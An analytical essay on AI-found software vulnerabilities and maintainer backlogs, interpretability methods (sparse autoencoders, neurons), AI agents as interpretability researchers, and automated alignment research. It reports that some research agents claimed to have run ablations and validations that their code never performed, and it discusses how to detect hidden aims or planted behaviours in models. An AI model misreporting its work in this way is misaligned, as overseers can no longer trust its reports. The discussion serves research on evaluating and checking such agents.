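| Patched share of reports | 6% | 12% |
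| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers fell further behind even though the patched share doubled. The number of reported flaws without a patch nearly tripled over those 164 days, as the number of reports grew by about 21 a day and the number of patches by about three.

In late August the dashboard had 421 patches, so maintainers had been patching about 3.4 flaws a day since May. They patched about 3.1 a day from then until November. Between the August and November updates, the number of reported findings in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists findings it has reported or plans to report, grew from about 2,300 to about 5,080. If the August ledger was complete, reports rose from about seven a day before that update to about 41 a day after it, so patching did not speed up even though reports were arriving nearly six times as fast.

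Delay explains some of this. If maintainers receive 100 reports a week and patch each flaw exactly ten weeks later, then after 12 weeks they will have received 1,200 reports and patched only 200 flaws, or 17%. They are not falling behind, because the number waiting stays at 1,000. A count taken soon after a surge of reports is therefore a poor guide to how many of those flaws maintainers will eventually patch.

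Delay cannot easily explain why so many of the older reports have no patch. Even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws reported by 22 May, about 970 of those 1,596 flaws would still have been unpatched more than five months later. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can only include patched flaws. Tracking all the reports from one month and counting how many have a patch after 30, 60 and 90 days would be more informative. If delay is the main explanation, the reports sent since August should produce a surge of patches around the turn of the year.

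The totals have also changed for reasons unrelated to maintainers' work. In November, Anthropic stopped counting many reports after discovering that they duplicated its other findings (*About this dashboard*, 2026). If the May total also contained duplicates, the patched share was already above 6% then and has risen by less than it seems.

### Triage or patching?

Anthropic calls human triage the "rate limiting step", and for checked reports that is clearly right. The firms had reviewed 5,008 candidates by 26 August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). From then until 2 November, they reviewed about 20 a day, while the models added 11,813 candidates. At that rate, the firms would need more than four years to review the 31,590 candidates still waiting.

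At many projects, the maintainers' time limits how many flaws get repaired. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly so that they could design patches. Ten times as many triage staff would only lengthen the queue at such a project, unless they also saved the maintainers work by removing false alarms. Finding flaws was the main limit until early 2026, but finding 1% more of them now leads to almost no extra repairs at these projects.

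### How far to trust the counts

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, has compared the figures on Anthropic's dashboard with those in its ledger several times. In September, Garrity (2026) pointed out in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, while the ledger listed only 202 as fixed. By November the figures were 629 and 217, and Garrity's main finding was that Anthropic had added only 15 fixes to the ledger in two months.

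Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, attributes much of the dispute to people using different figures. The larger figure includes every reported flaw that maintainers have since repaired, while the smaller includes only ledger entries marked "fixed". By the larger count, there were 208 new patches in those two months. Garrity still has a fair complaint, because outsiders cannot match most of the 629 patches to particular flaws until the disclosure window closes and Anthropic names the affected project.

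His criticism about severity is stronger. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A high share is expected because Anthropic reports the most serious findings first; in May, Claude gave those ratings to only 27% of all candidates. But the outside firms also found Claude's ratings too high. By May, they and Anthropic had reviewed 1,752 candidates that Claude rated high or critical, and had confirmed 90.6% as real flaws but only 62.4% as high or critical. Someone therefore has to check the severity before deciding which flaw to fix first.

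The firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they had reviewed as of November, up from 91.4% in August. This share should also be interpreted with caution, because it includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix, and it covers only the 17% of candidates that the firms have reviewed. Between August and November, the number of confirmed findings rose by 1,433 although the firms reviewed only 1,368 more, so part of the increase in the share must come from changes to older verdicts or to what Anthropic counts.

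Unchecked reports can be much less reliable. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that of the 34 examined so far, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as low-severity ones. This suggests that so few reports lead to a patch partly because many need none. If the same fraction of all unchecked reports were false, about 870 real flaws would have been waiting for a patch in May and about 2,660 in November. One project is a poor basis for an estimate, but the backlog would still have tripled.

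Bruce Schneier had broader doubts. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026), he wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without details. The ledger partly addresses this. Each entry contains a hash, a digital fingerprint of the finding, so when Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can check that they match what it recorded. But a hash cannot show that the flaw was dangerous, and the ledger does not cover what Glasswing's partners found in their own products. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) puts the total for the whole project at more than 100,000 vulnerabilities, most of which outsiders cannot check.

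### Firefox and curl

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had enough staff to handle the reports. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 reported its first flaw in Firefox after 20 minutes. Three Anthropic researchers checked it, and by the time they had submitted it, Claude had found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla told the researchers to send all of Claude's findings in bulk without checking each one. They sent 112 reports, including 22 vulnerabilities that Claude had found in two weeks.

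Mozilla then built its own system around Claude and other models. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Claude Mythos Preview had found 271 of the 423 for a single release, and Mozilla rated 180 of those as high severity. More than 100 people contributed code, and others triaged bugs, tested the repairs and managed the releases. Mozilla's engineers generally treat certain kinds of memory error as serious without working out whether an attacker could exploit them, which shortens triage and leaves more time for repairs.

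The curl project has far fewer people. Stenberg (2025) reports in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that in September 2025 seven maintainers handled three or four security reports a week and could spend hours or days assessing one. For part of October 2026 they received about ten a day (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, 24 October 2026). At two hours per report, assessing them would take 140 hours a week, before any repairs. One vulnerability can also need several patches, because people keep using old versions. After curl published 24 vulnerabilities with one release that month, Stenberg prepared 55 patches for three older versions (*Daniel's week*, 16 October 2026).

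In response, the curl team has asked people since 26 October to publicly report flaws of low or medium severity, which make up over 90% of submissions. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, hopes that more people will help assess and repair these flaws, but accepts that attackers will also learn of them earlier. The change does not reduce the work per report, so it helps only if enough competent people volunteer.

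Vulnerabilities are easier to fix when a company owns the code. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and proposes repairs. Its users patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after its launch, while the open-source programme had 97 patches by the same date. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to ownership, since a company can change its own code at once, whereas an outsider has to report the flaw and wait for a volunteer to fix it. The two groups of flaws may also differ in how hard they are to fix.

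### Fewer flaws to find

The most reliable way to relieve maintainers is to create fewer flaws. Josh Aas (2026), who argues for memory-safe languages such as Rust, predicted in July that well-resourced projects might remove up to 95% of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of the year. He still thinks AI audits can't replace safer languages. Some projects will receive reports of more flaws than they can ever fix one by one, and every change to a program, including a security patch, can introduce a new flaw.

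Suppose a project adds ten flaws a month, and its audits find and repair a fifth of the existing flaws each month. The number of flaws settles at 50, where ten new ones balance ten repairs. If a safer language prevents six of the ten new flaws, the number settles at 20, and the team repairs only four a month. Preventing a flaw also avoids the work of triaging and reporting it, then writing and installing a patch. The project must pay for the move to the new language, though Aas expects AI to make that much cheaper too.

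Aas also predicts that projects without the means or the motivation to audit their code will become trivial to attack, and his main remedy is to make AI audits cheaper. Cheaper audits would help a project that nobody has scanned, but would do little for curl, which already gets more findings than it can handle.

### Can agents take over the rest?

Agents can already do much of the technical work in triage. Mozilla's system has a model build a test case that triggers the suspected bug, and discards bugs it cannot reproduce. This gives part of triage a clear test of success, but whether a reproducible bug matters is less clear-cut. Stenberg complains of AI-written reports about combinations of options that no real application would use, and such reports may still include a test case that works perfectly.

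Removing duplicates has been a weak point. Poireault writes that by 8 October Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who wanted them in bulk. By 2 November Anthropic had removed duplicates and withdrawn other reports, which cut its count by roughly a third, to 3,225.

Better triage might also raise the share of flaws that get repaired. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted search that checks every finding and attaches reproducible evidence before reporting it. It has sent 120 findings to 15 projects, an average of eight each, and the projects have repaired 80% of them. Anthropic's programme has a similar average of 7.5 reports per project, with a patched share of 12%. Careful checking may explain much of the gap, but so may the choice of projects and the age of the reports.

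Agents can write patches too. Ben Asher and colleagues give a patching agent automatic checks that test whether the original flaw can still be triggered and whether the program still passes its existing tests. The agent keeps trying until its patch passes both checks. Such a patch can still be wrong, for instance if it blocks the input in the test case but leaves a similar input dangerous. Ben Asher and colleagues therefore advise maintainers to review an agent's patch as strictly as any other patch from an outsider. Anthropic's *Claude Security* likewise drafts a patch for each confirmed flaw and leaves the decision to a person.

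The review takes time that overloaded projects don't have. Contributors sent curl many more AI-assisted changes in the autumn of 2026, and Stenberg suspects that some of them did not understand their own submissions. The project now allows each contributor only two open proposals at a time, which suggests that it is short of time to review patches rather than people to write them.

Anthropic reports in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that it has given $4 million to open-source security organisations and is offering $35 million in credits for using Claude. Credits are useful where agents can reduce a maintainer's work, for example by removing duplicates or testing a patch. Where a trusted person has to read and approve each change, paying another maintainer's salary would probably help more than credits.

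Maintainers will soon have less time as well. For flaws it reports from January 2027, Anthropic will normally wait 30 days before publishing details of serious ones and 45 days for the rest, down from 90. Zorz (2026) explains in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the wait is shorter because other people using AI are now more likely to find the same flaw. Garrity had already found 18 cases in the ledger where maintainers repaired a flaw before Anthropic reported it. A shorter deadline will speed up maintainers who were putting the work off, but it gives no extra hours to those already working as fast as they can. Anthropic may grant 14 more days to maintainers who are making progress, and its policy is to agree on a pace each project can sustain.

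If patches came out faster, users would then be under more pressure to install them quickly. Aas warns that once a patch is out, attackers can use AI to compare the old version with the new one, work out what the flaw was and attack anyone who has not updated. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, users generally have 30 days after a patch before the company publishes the full technical details, but an attacker who can compare the two versions doesn't need to wait for them.

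## Interpretability: missing methods, and what agents can do without them

A researcher who thinks that some part of a language model detects lies can't test this as decisively as a software maintainer can test a bug report, by running the test case and seeing whether the program fails. Colleagues may not even agree that the researcher examined the right part.

### What a complete explanation would require

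A company's AI assistant might recommend one supplier over another because it compared their prices, because it guessed which one the user already preferred, or because it learned in training to favour that supplier and conceal the fact. It could give the same answer and the same stated reasons in all three cases. A complete explanation would identify the computation that produced the recommendation and correctly predict what the assistant would recommend if the prices or the user's opinions were different. Researchers could then find a hidden aim without first thinking of a situation that exposes it.

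A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Every layer of the network adds something to that list. Attention heads add information from earlier tokens. Each neuron calculates a single number, its activation, and adds a fixed list of numbers multiplied by that activation. Researchers can record all of this, but they have no agreed method for four of the steps that lead from the recording to an explanation:

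1. Choosing the unit. They could explain single neurons, attention heads, groups of these, or patterns that stretch across many neurons.
2. Testing the explanation. One that fits every example so far may describe a side effect and not a cause.
3. Scaling it up. It can take several people months to explain one small behaviour of a small model.
4. Knowing what is missing. An account of 95% of a model's computation could leave out the part that matters for safety.

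Researchers usually test an explanation by interfering with the model. Most models complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In activation patching, researchers run the model on this sentence but replace one attention head's output with the output that head gave for a different sentence. If the model stops answering "Mary", the head matters here. If the answer stays the same, the head may still matter, because some models have backup heads that can do the same job.

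### Sparse autoencoders

For several years, most researchers thought that the neuron was the wrong unit of analysis. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1, responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across several neurons.

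A layer with two neurons could store three concepts in this way. France might be stored as the activations (1, 0), rain as (−0.5, 0.87) and football as (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron responds to all three concepts and the second to two, so neither neuron represents a single concept, but the two activations together still show which concept is present. This works only if the concepts rarely occur together. For a text about all three, the activations add up to (0, 0), the same as for a text about none of them.

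Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders to undo the mixing. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that takes a list of activations x from the model and computes

f = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Vf + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f is a feature, and there are usually many more features than entries in x. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild x from the features, and x̂ is the result. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise

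|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term penalises a poor copy and the second penalises using many features at once. In the small example, an autoencoder with three features could learn one for France, one for rain and one for football. Researchers choose λ, and a higher value gives them fewer active features to interpret but a worse copy.

The copies were often bad. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that replacing the activations at one point in a language model with the best available autoencoder's copy usually made the model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying a circuit, a group of parts that together perform one task, requires autoencoders at several points, which can make the predictions even worse. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that nobody knew how to evaluate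 an autoencoder's quality, but guessed that autoencoders could be useful anyway.

The usual summary measures often fail to distinguish an autoencoder that has found something the model learned from one that has found patterns that would also appear in a network with random weights. For safety, the bigger worry is the part of the model's activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, because a hidden goal could be represented there.

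### The return to neurons

In 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features, and introduced a method for tracing circuits through them. If that holds generally, researchers can study the model itself without worrying about how well a second network copies it.

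In October, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field had misread its original evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to produce that evidence. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing the car there for later use. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit like it. Cammarata also found that the neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review.

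Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% of those in the new version were. When Cammarata made the network smaller, its neurons became more general rather than responding to unrelated things. For example, one neuron covered many kinds of car.

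The evidence from language models is less complete. Each neuron has two "poles", the positive and negative sides of its activation. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. The difference between these results doesn't measure improvement, because the models, the tools and the standard all changed.

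How many jobs a neuron has depends a lot on the standard used, as Cammarata admits. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata counts such growth as one job with offshoots, but a stricter judge might count two or three jobs. The standard can also be too loose, because an imaginative judge could find a connection between almost any two things.

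Prediction is a better test of a description than relatedness, because vague descriptions predict badly. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others had agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each. Using only the description, another AI model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off. Agents could also write text that activated a neuron more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection.

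The 95% accuracy can be misleading when a neuron rarely fires. If a neuron fires on one passage in a hundred, and the model misjudges 5% of the passages that activate it and 5% of those that don't, only about one in six of the passages the model picks out will activate the neuron. That is far better than chance, but it would be a poor way to detect rare events. The writing test is more impressive, because it shows that the description works beyond the examples it came from.

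Tigges and colleagues also switched off the 92.2% of neuron activations that were weakest at each moment, which raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, by 2.9%. If ten times the training compute lowered loss by 10%, this would be like training with about half the compute, a much smaller reduction than Bushnaq estimated for autoencoders. But a large effect on a rare behaviour can barely change the average loss. If a behaviour involves one token in 100,000, doubling the loss on those tokens by switching off the weak neurons would raise the average by about 0.001%.

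In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to a model's output, whereas most earlier work studied what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model adds the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so its output is the same even though its inputs look unrelated. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This does not show that each neuron has only one job, because the measure would miss a neuron that added "John" in one text and "tax" in another but never both together.

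Bigger models may still be harder to understand. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep active for each token if loss could rise by no more than the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model needed about 20 times as many neurons as the smallest. Someone tracing a circuit has to deal with all of those neurons, however small their share of the model. The model that Tigges and colleagues studied needed about 320 per layer, which would come to about 12,800 per token in a 40-layer network.

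*Media Monitor* also reports two sceptical reactions to Cammarata's essay. Christopher Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Potts's remark is too harsh on the later measurements, but Hilton's is compatible with most of what Cammarata found, because someone can understand each part of a model without understanding what the parts do together.

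### Too little knowledge, or too few people checking?

Both sides of the argument about what limits interpretability can cite the dispute over neurons. Those who blame missing knowledge can point out that researchers worked for years without settling which unit to study. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, began with a theory of how training selects circuits and concluded that the harder problem was to say what a circuit is. Adding researchers won't make measurements of circuits consistent if the researchers don't agree on where one circuit ends and the next begins.

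Two leading teams have also moved away from the goal of explaining everything. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on problems that matter for safety. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, which now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. These changes are only partial evidence that a lack of knowledge limits progress, because Lindsey's main reasons are practical. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing down its reasoning, so its text may give less warning of misbehaviour, and Anthropic needs help now to investigate misbehaviour that has already happened.

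The case for a labour constraint starts with the circuit of cars and dogs, a single example published in 2020 that helped persuade much of the field that interpreting individual neurons was hopeless. Checking it took no new theory, but Cammarata had to spend many months re-examining old networks with better tools. Somebody else could have done this years earlier, but there were few people to do it. Goodfire's best guess in 2025, in *On Optimism for Interpretability*, was that fewer than 150 people worldwide research interpretability full-time.

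A lot of the work is also routine. If a model has five million neurons and a person needs ten minutes to describe each one, describing them all takes about 830,000 hours, or about 460 working years. Scaling up a method also requires engineers. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations worked together to reproduce and extend circuit tracing, a method of following a model's computation step by step. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, who reviewed the results, compare the field to biology, where understanding accumulates from many separate investigations.

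Some researchers think this accumulation is going well. Goodfire argues that complex systems generally turn out to have understandable structure, and that a neural network is easier to study than a cell because researchers can measure every part and repeat any experiment. Researchers also keep developing new methods. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced a technique that shows which concepts a model is ready to put into words, including reasoning steps that never appear in its answer. Shone and Dunlap were using it to interpret neurons less than five months later.

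Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, written before the dispute over neurons began, replied to sceptics who say that powerful networks are too complex for anyone to understand. Potts argues that people designed and built these systems, which are closed and deterministic, so they should be easier to understand than living things. This is only half convincing, because people designed the training process but not the computation it produced. The ability to inspect and rerun everything is a better reason for hope, although it removes only a shortage of tools, not of ideas.

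Potts argues, against critics, that interpretability has improved AI systems. The example is the discovery of induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, which led to better designs for another type of network. Potts also answers those who expect simple methods with more computing power to beat anything based on human insight, using the example of how models keep track of word order. Enlarging the old method would not have been enough for very long texts, and researchers found better methods by studying what models had learned.

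Potts concedes the sceptics' point about safety, and has no example of interpretability making a model safer. When a version of GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody analysed the model's internals to find or fix the problem. Potts would rely on large-scale adversarial testing in the near term while investing in interpretability for later.

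Interpretability has made some progress since then. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to examine models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and a test of the model's answers could easily miss this. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in specially trained models. But neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so understanding a model's parts is not always the best way to monitor it.

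Ten times as many researchers in 2020 might well have corrected the mistake about neurons sooner, but only if some of them had questioned it. If they had all accepted superposition, they would have built more autoencoders instead. So in choosing which unit to study, the field probably had too few people checking its assumptions. Finding hidden aims is a different problem, because even a correct label on every neuron would not show which combination of neurons amounts to an intention to deceive.

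### Agents as interpretability researchers

Agents have made it much easier to check things. In *J-space, open models*, Elie describes having Claude Fable run six experiments, almost by itself, to follow up on the paper by Gurnee and colleagues. Elie would never have had time for the experiments otherwise, but is not an expert in the field and warns that the designs may not make sense to someone who is. Goodfire's Bissell, Byun and Balsam also used agents for open-ended experiments and published their practical lessons in *You and Your Research Agent* (2025).

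Interpretability looks ideal for agents. Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, calls it a "dream problem" because the experiments need only a model and some computing power, and researchers can test claims by intervening on the model. Tan thinks by 2025 the bottleneck had already moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them.

The simplest way to evaluate an agent is to check whether it reaches the same conclusions as human experts. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tried this on six circuits that researchers had already explained, including two for the sentence about Mary and John. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the parts of each circuit and asked what each part did. The agent proposed several hypotheses, chose experiments, and revised its ideas, using about 14 tool calls per part.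 A second model, GPT-5, judged whether the agent's explanations matched the published ones.

The agent's explanations were fairly close to the human ones. But Claude did about as well when it received a fixed set of results and had to answer at once, without running its own experiments. Either the extra experiments added little, or the score could not measure what they added. Haklay and colleagues favour the second possibility, because the agent often tested its ideas on new kinds of sentence, and the score compares only final answers.

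### What a match with a human explanation leaves open

An agent can match the experts without learning anything from its experiments. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the best-known circuit for the sentence about Mary and John, it listed individual attention heads and their roles from memory. It had not mentioned recognising the task during the analysis. For another circuit, which it had not memorised, it guessed an explanation close to the published one.

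To test how much Claude relied on the experimental results, Haklay and colleagues blended them with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy hardly changed until more than 70% of the blend was shuffled, and then fell sharply, so Claude did use the results. But it could have performed well with heavily corrupted data either because the real pattern was still visible or because it filled the gaps from memory.

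The published explanation may also be wrong. Researchers had labelled one attention head as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 passages, and the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent graded against the label would lose marks for disagreeing with it, even though the agent's answer might be better.

Haklay and colleagues also devised a test that needs no human explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model. On this basis, they scored each grouping of heads from −1 to 1, where a positive score means that heads are more like others in their own group than those in the nearest other group. Across five circuits, the experts' groups averaged about 0.13, the agent's about zero and random groups about −0.24. Even the experts' average was not high, and on one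 circuit they scored only 0.02.

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 84 small networks whose circuits have known functions. This avoided both memorised answers and doubtful labels. Each network imitates a short program, such as one that counts letters or sorts a list, so the program shows what every part should do. The agent observes a part, forms a hypothesis and tests it by interfering with the network. If the test fails, the agent tries again, up to three times. The table covers 163 parts, but people rated the test plans for a sample of only 17.

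| Model | Correct type of role | Correct account of the whole task | Code that ran without error | Soundness of test plans (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1.41 |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 67% | 25% | 62% | 0.71 |

There were only five types of role, and always choosing the most common one would have been right 44% of the time, so the first column makes the agents look slightly better than they are. The three strongest models nearly always formed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but they had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests but often wrote code that failed, while Claude's code usually worked but its tests were less conclusive. Newer models probably make fewer coding mistakes.

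A test that an agent never runs is harder to notice than code that crashes. Khan and colleagues gave Claude Code 31 of the circuits without their step-by-step procedure. It interfered with the network in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in four it worked out the task from the examples without even loading the network. Yet it described the overall task correctly as often as the agent that had to test its hypotheses, about 77% of the time, so a score based on final answers would have missed the difference.

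Khan and colleagues also tested their agent on ten parts of the language model Llama-3-8B that are involved in adding three numbers. When it used Claude, the agent explained eight correctly. When it used Gemini, which had given the best accounts of whole tasks in the small networks, it got one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook a signal that only correlated with the answer for a cause of it.

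Improvement on a set of measures can be misleading too. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, had an agent refine descriptions of autoencoder features in up to four rounds. At least one refined description scored better than the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But if all five descriptions of a feature were equally good, one of the four refined ones would score highest 80% of the time by chance. An individual case is more persuasive, in which the original description of a feature was about understanding technology and troubleshooting, and the agent discovered that the feature responded to informal French.

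Some agents also report tests that they have not done. Tan and colleagues built another agent, MechEvalAgent, to review interpretability research by agents. It checks whether the code follows the plan, whether another agent can reproduce the result, and whether the finding holds in new situations. They found agents that claimed to have run ablation studies, which switch off part of a model, but whose code showed no ablations. Other agents claimed to have tested a cause using a check that could not test it. One claimed to have validated a circuit when it had only checked whether the circuit's parts were on the list it had started with.

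Tan gives examples of these failures but no rates, so they may be uncommon. Comparing a report with its code should catch many of them. Checking whether a finding holds in new situations is harder, because human reviewers disagree about what it means for a finding to generalise. Tan also says nobody yet knows how to evaluate MechEvalAgent.

### Can a score replace the missing definition?

Some optimists think that agents could make progress without anyone first agreeing on what a good explanation is. Their argument is that researchers can measure whether an explanation is useful:

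1. Researchers collect questions about a model that are expensive to answer by experiment but easy to check afterwards. One might be which of 1,000 extra training examples would improve the model most.
2. An agent uses some of these questions to invent a method for analysing the model's internals.
3. A second agent uses the analysis to answer other questions, which the inventor never saw.
4. The method's score is how much more accurate or cheaper those answers are than the second agent's answers without the analysis.

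If the second agent gets 60% of the new questions right by itself and 75% with the analysis, the method has found something useful, whether its units are neurons, features or something nobody has named. An agent could try thousands of methods and keep the best. About 25 kinds of question might be enough to start with. The argument is strong for questions like these, because scoring methods this way makes part of interpretability a well-defined task.

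However, a method could help people predict a model's behaviour without giving them a clearer idea of its aims. It might produce a separate set of shortcuts for each kind of question. Testing on unseen questions makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

A bigger difficulty is that the questions need checkable answers. testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that researchers originally wanted to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had expected. No list of questions can include those situations in advance. Another AI model could judge whether the analysis had exposed a hidden aim, but an agent that tried thousands of methods against that judge would eventually find one that exploited its mistakes. A model might also pursue an aim over a much longer period than the test questions cover.

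Researchers can partly get around this by planting an aim in a model and seeing whether an auditor finds it. Shone and Dunlap similarly used neurons to look for hidden behaviours that training had added to a model. They could compare each neuron with its counterpart in the original model, which narrowed the search considerably. An aim that developed gradually during the original training might leave no such difference to find. Researchers have to judge how far success with planted aims carries over to natural ones, and people often judge such questions poorly. Agents could repeat the test on thousands of models with planted aims, but that would not measure how often they miss aims that nobody planted.

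## Experiments with automated alignment researchers

In 2026 Anthropic ran two experiments with automated alignment researchers (AARs) on problems where a computer could score every attempt, unlike in most interpretability work.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

The first experiment, published in April, was about weak-to-strong supervision, the training of a capable model on answers from a less capable one. People may one day have to train AI systems much smarter than themselves, and they will make mistakes when judging those systems' work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes how a small model can stand in for the people. Ideally, the strong model learns what the small model's answers were meant to teach without copying their errors.

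In the main task, a model read two chatbot replies and predicted which one people had preferred. The teacher, an open model with half a billion parameters, labelled the training examples, and the student was a model about eight times as large. The measure of success was the "performance gap recovered" (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the student's score after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 70% after learning only from the teacher has recovered half of the gap, so its PGR is 0.5.

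Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two of them spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. In the example, these scores correspond to 64.6% and 79.4% correct. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, including the computing power for training.

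The agents chose their own ideas, ran their own experiments and shared findings on a forum. One of their simple methods, which had a PGR of 0.68, trained the student first on the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all the examples. A stranger method scored 0.75 by discarding half of the examples. It tended to keep those where the teacher gave the same label to texts that the strong model represents similarly.

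Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' 800. They also tuned known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. Nobody knows how long people would have needed to reach 0.97, so the agents' hours cannot be converted into effective labour.

### Did the methods work elsewhere?

Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks, adjusting only their settings. The better one had a PGR of 0.94 at judging answers to mathematical problems and 0.47 at judging computer code, about twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code, because it relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were poor for code.

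Anthropic tested one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using its own training system, and got an improvement of half a point, which could have been chance. Anthropic calls this method the agents' most effective, but according to the technical report it had scored 0.78. Wen and colleagues suspect that they extracted too weak a signal from the larger model. The trial tested only one idea, applied in one simple way, so it is weak evidence that the methods fail on large models, but there is no evidence yet that they work.

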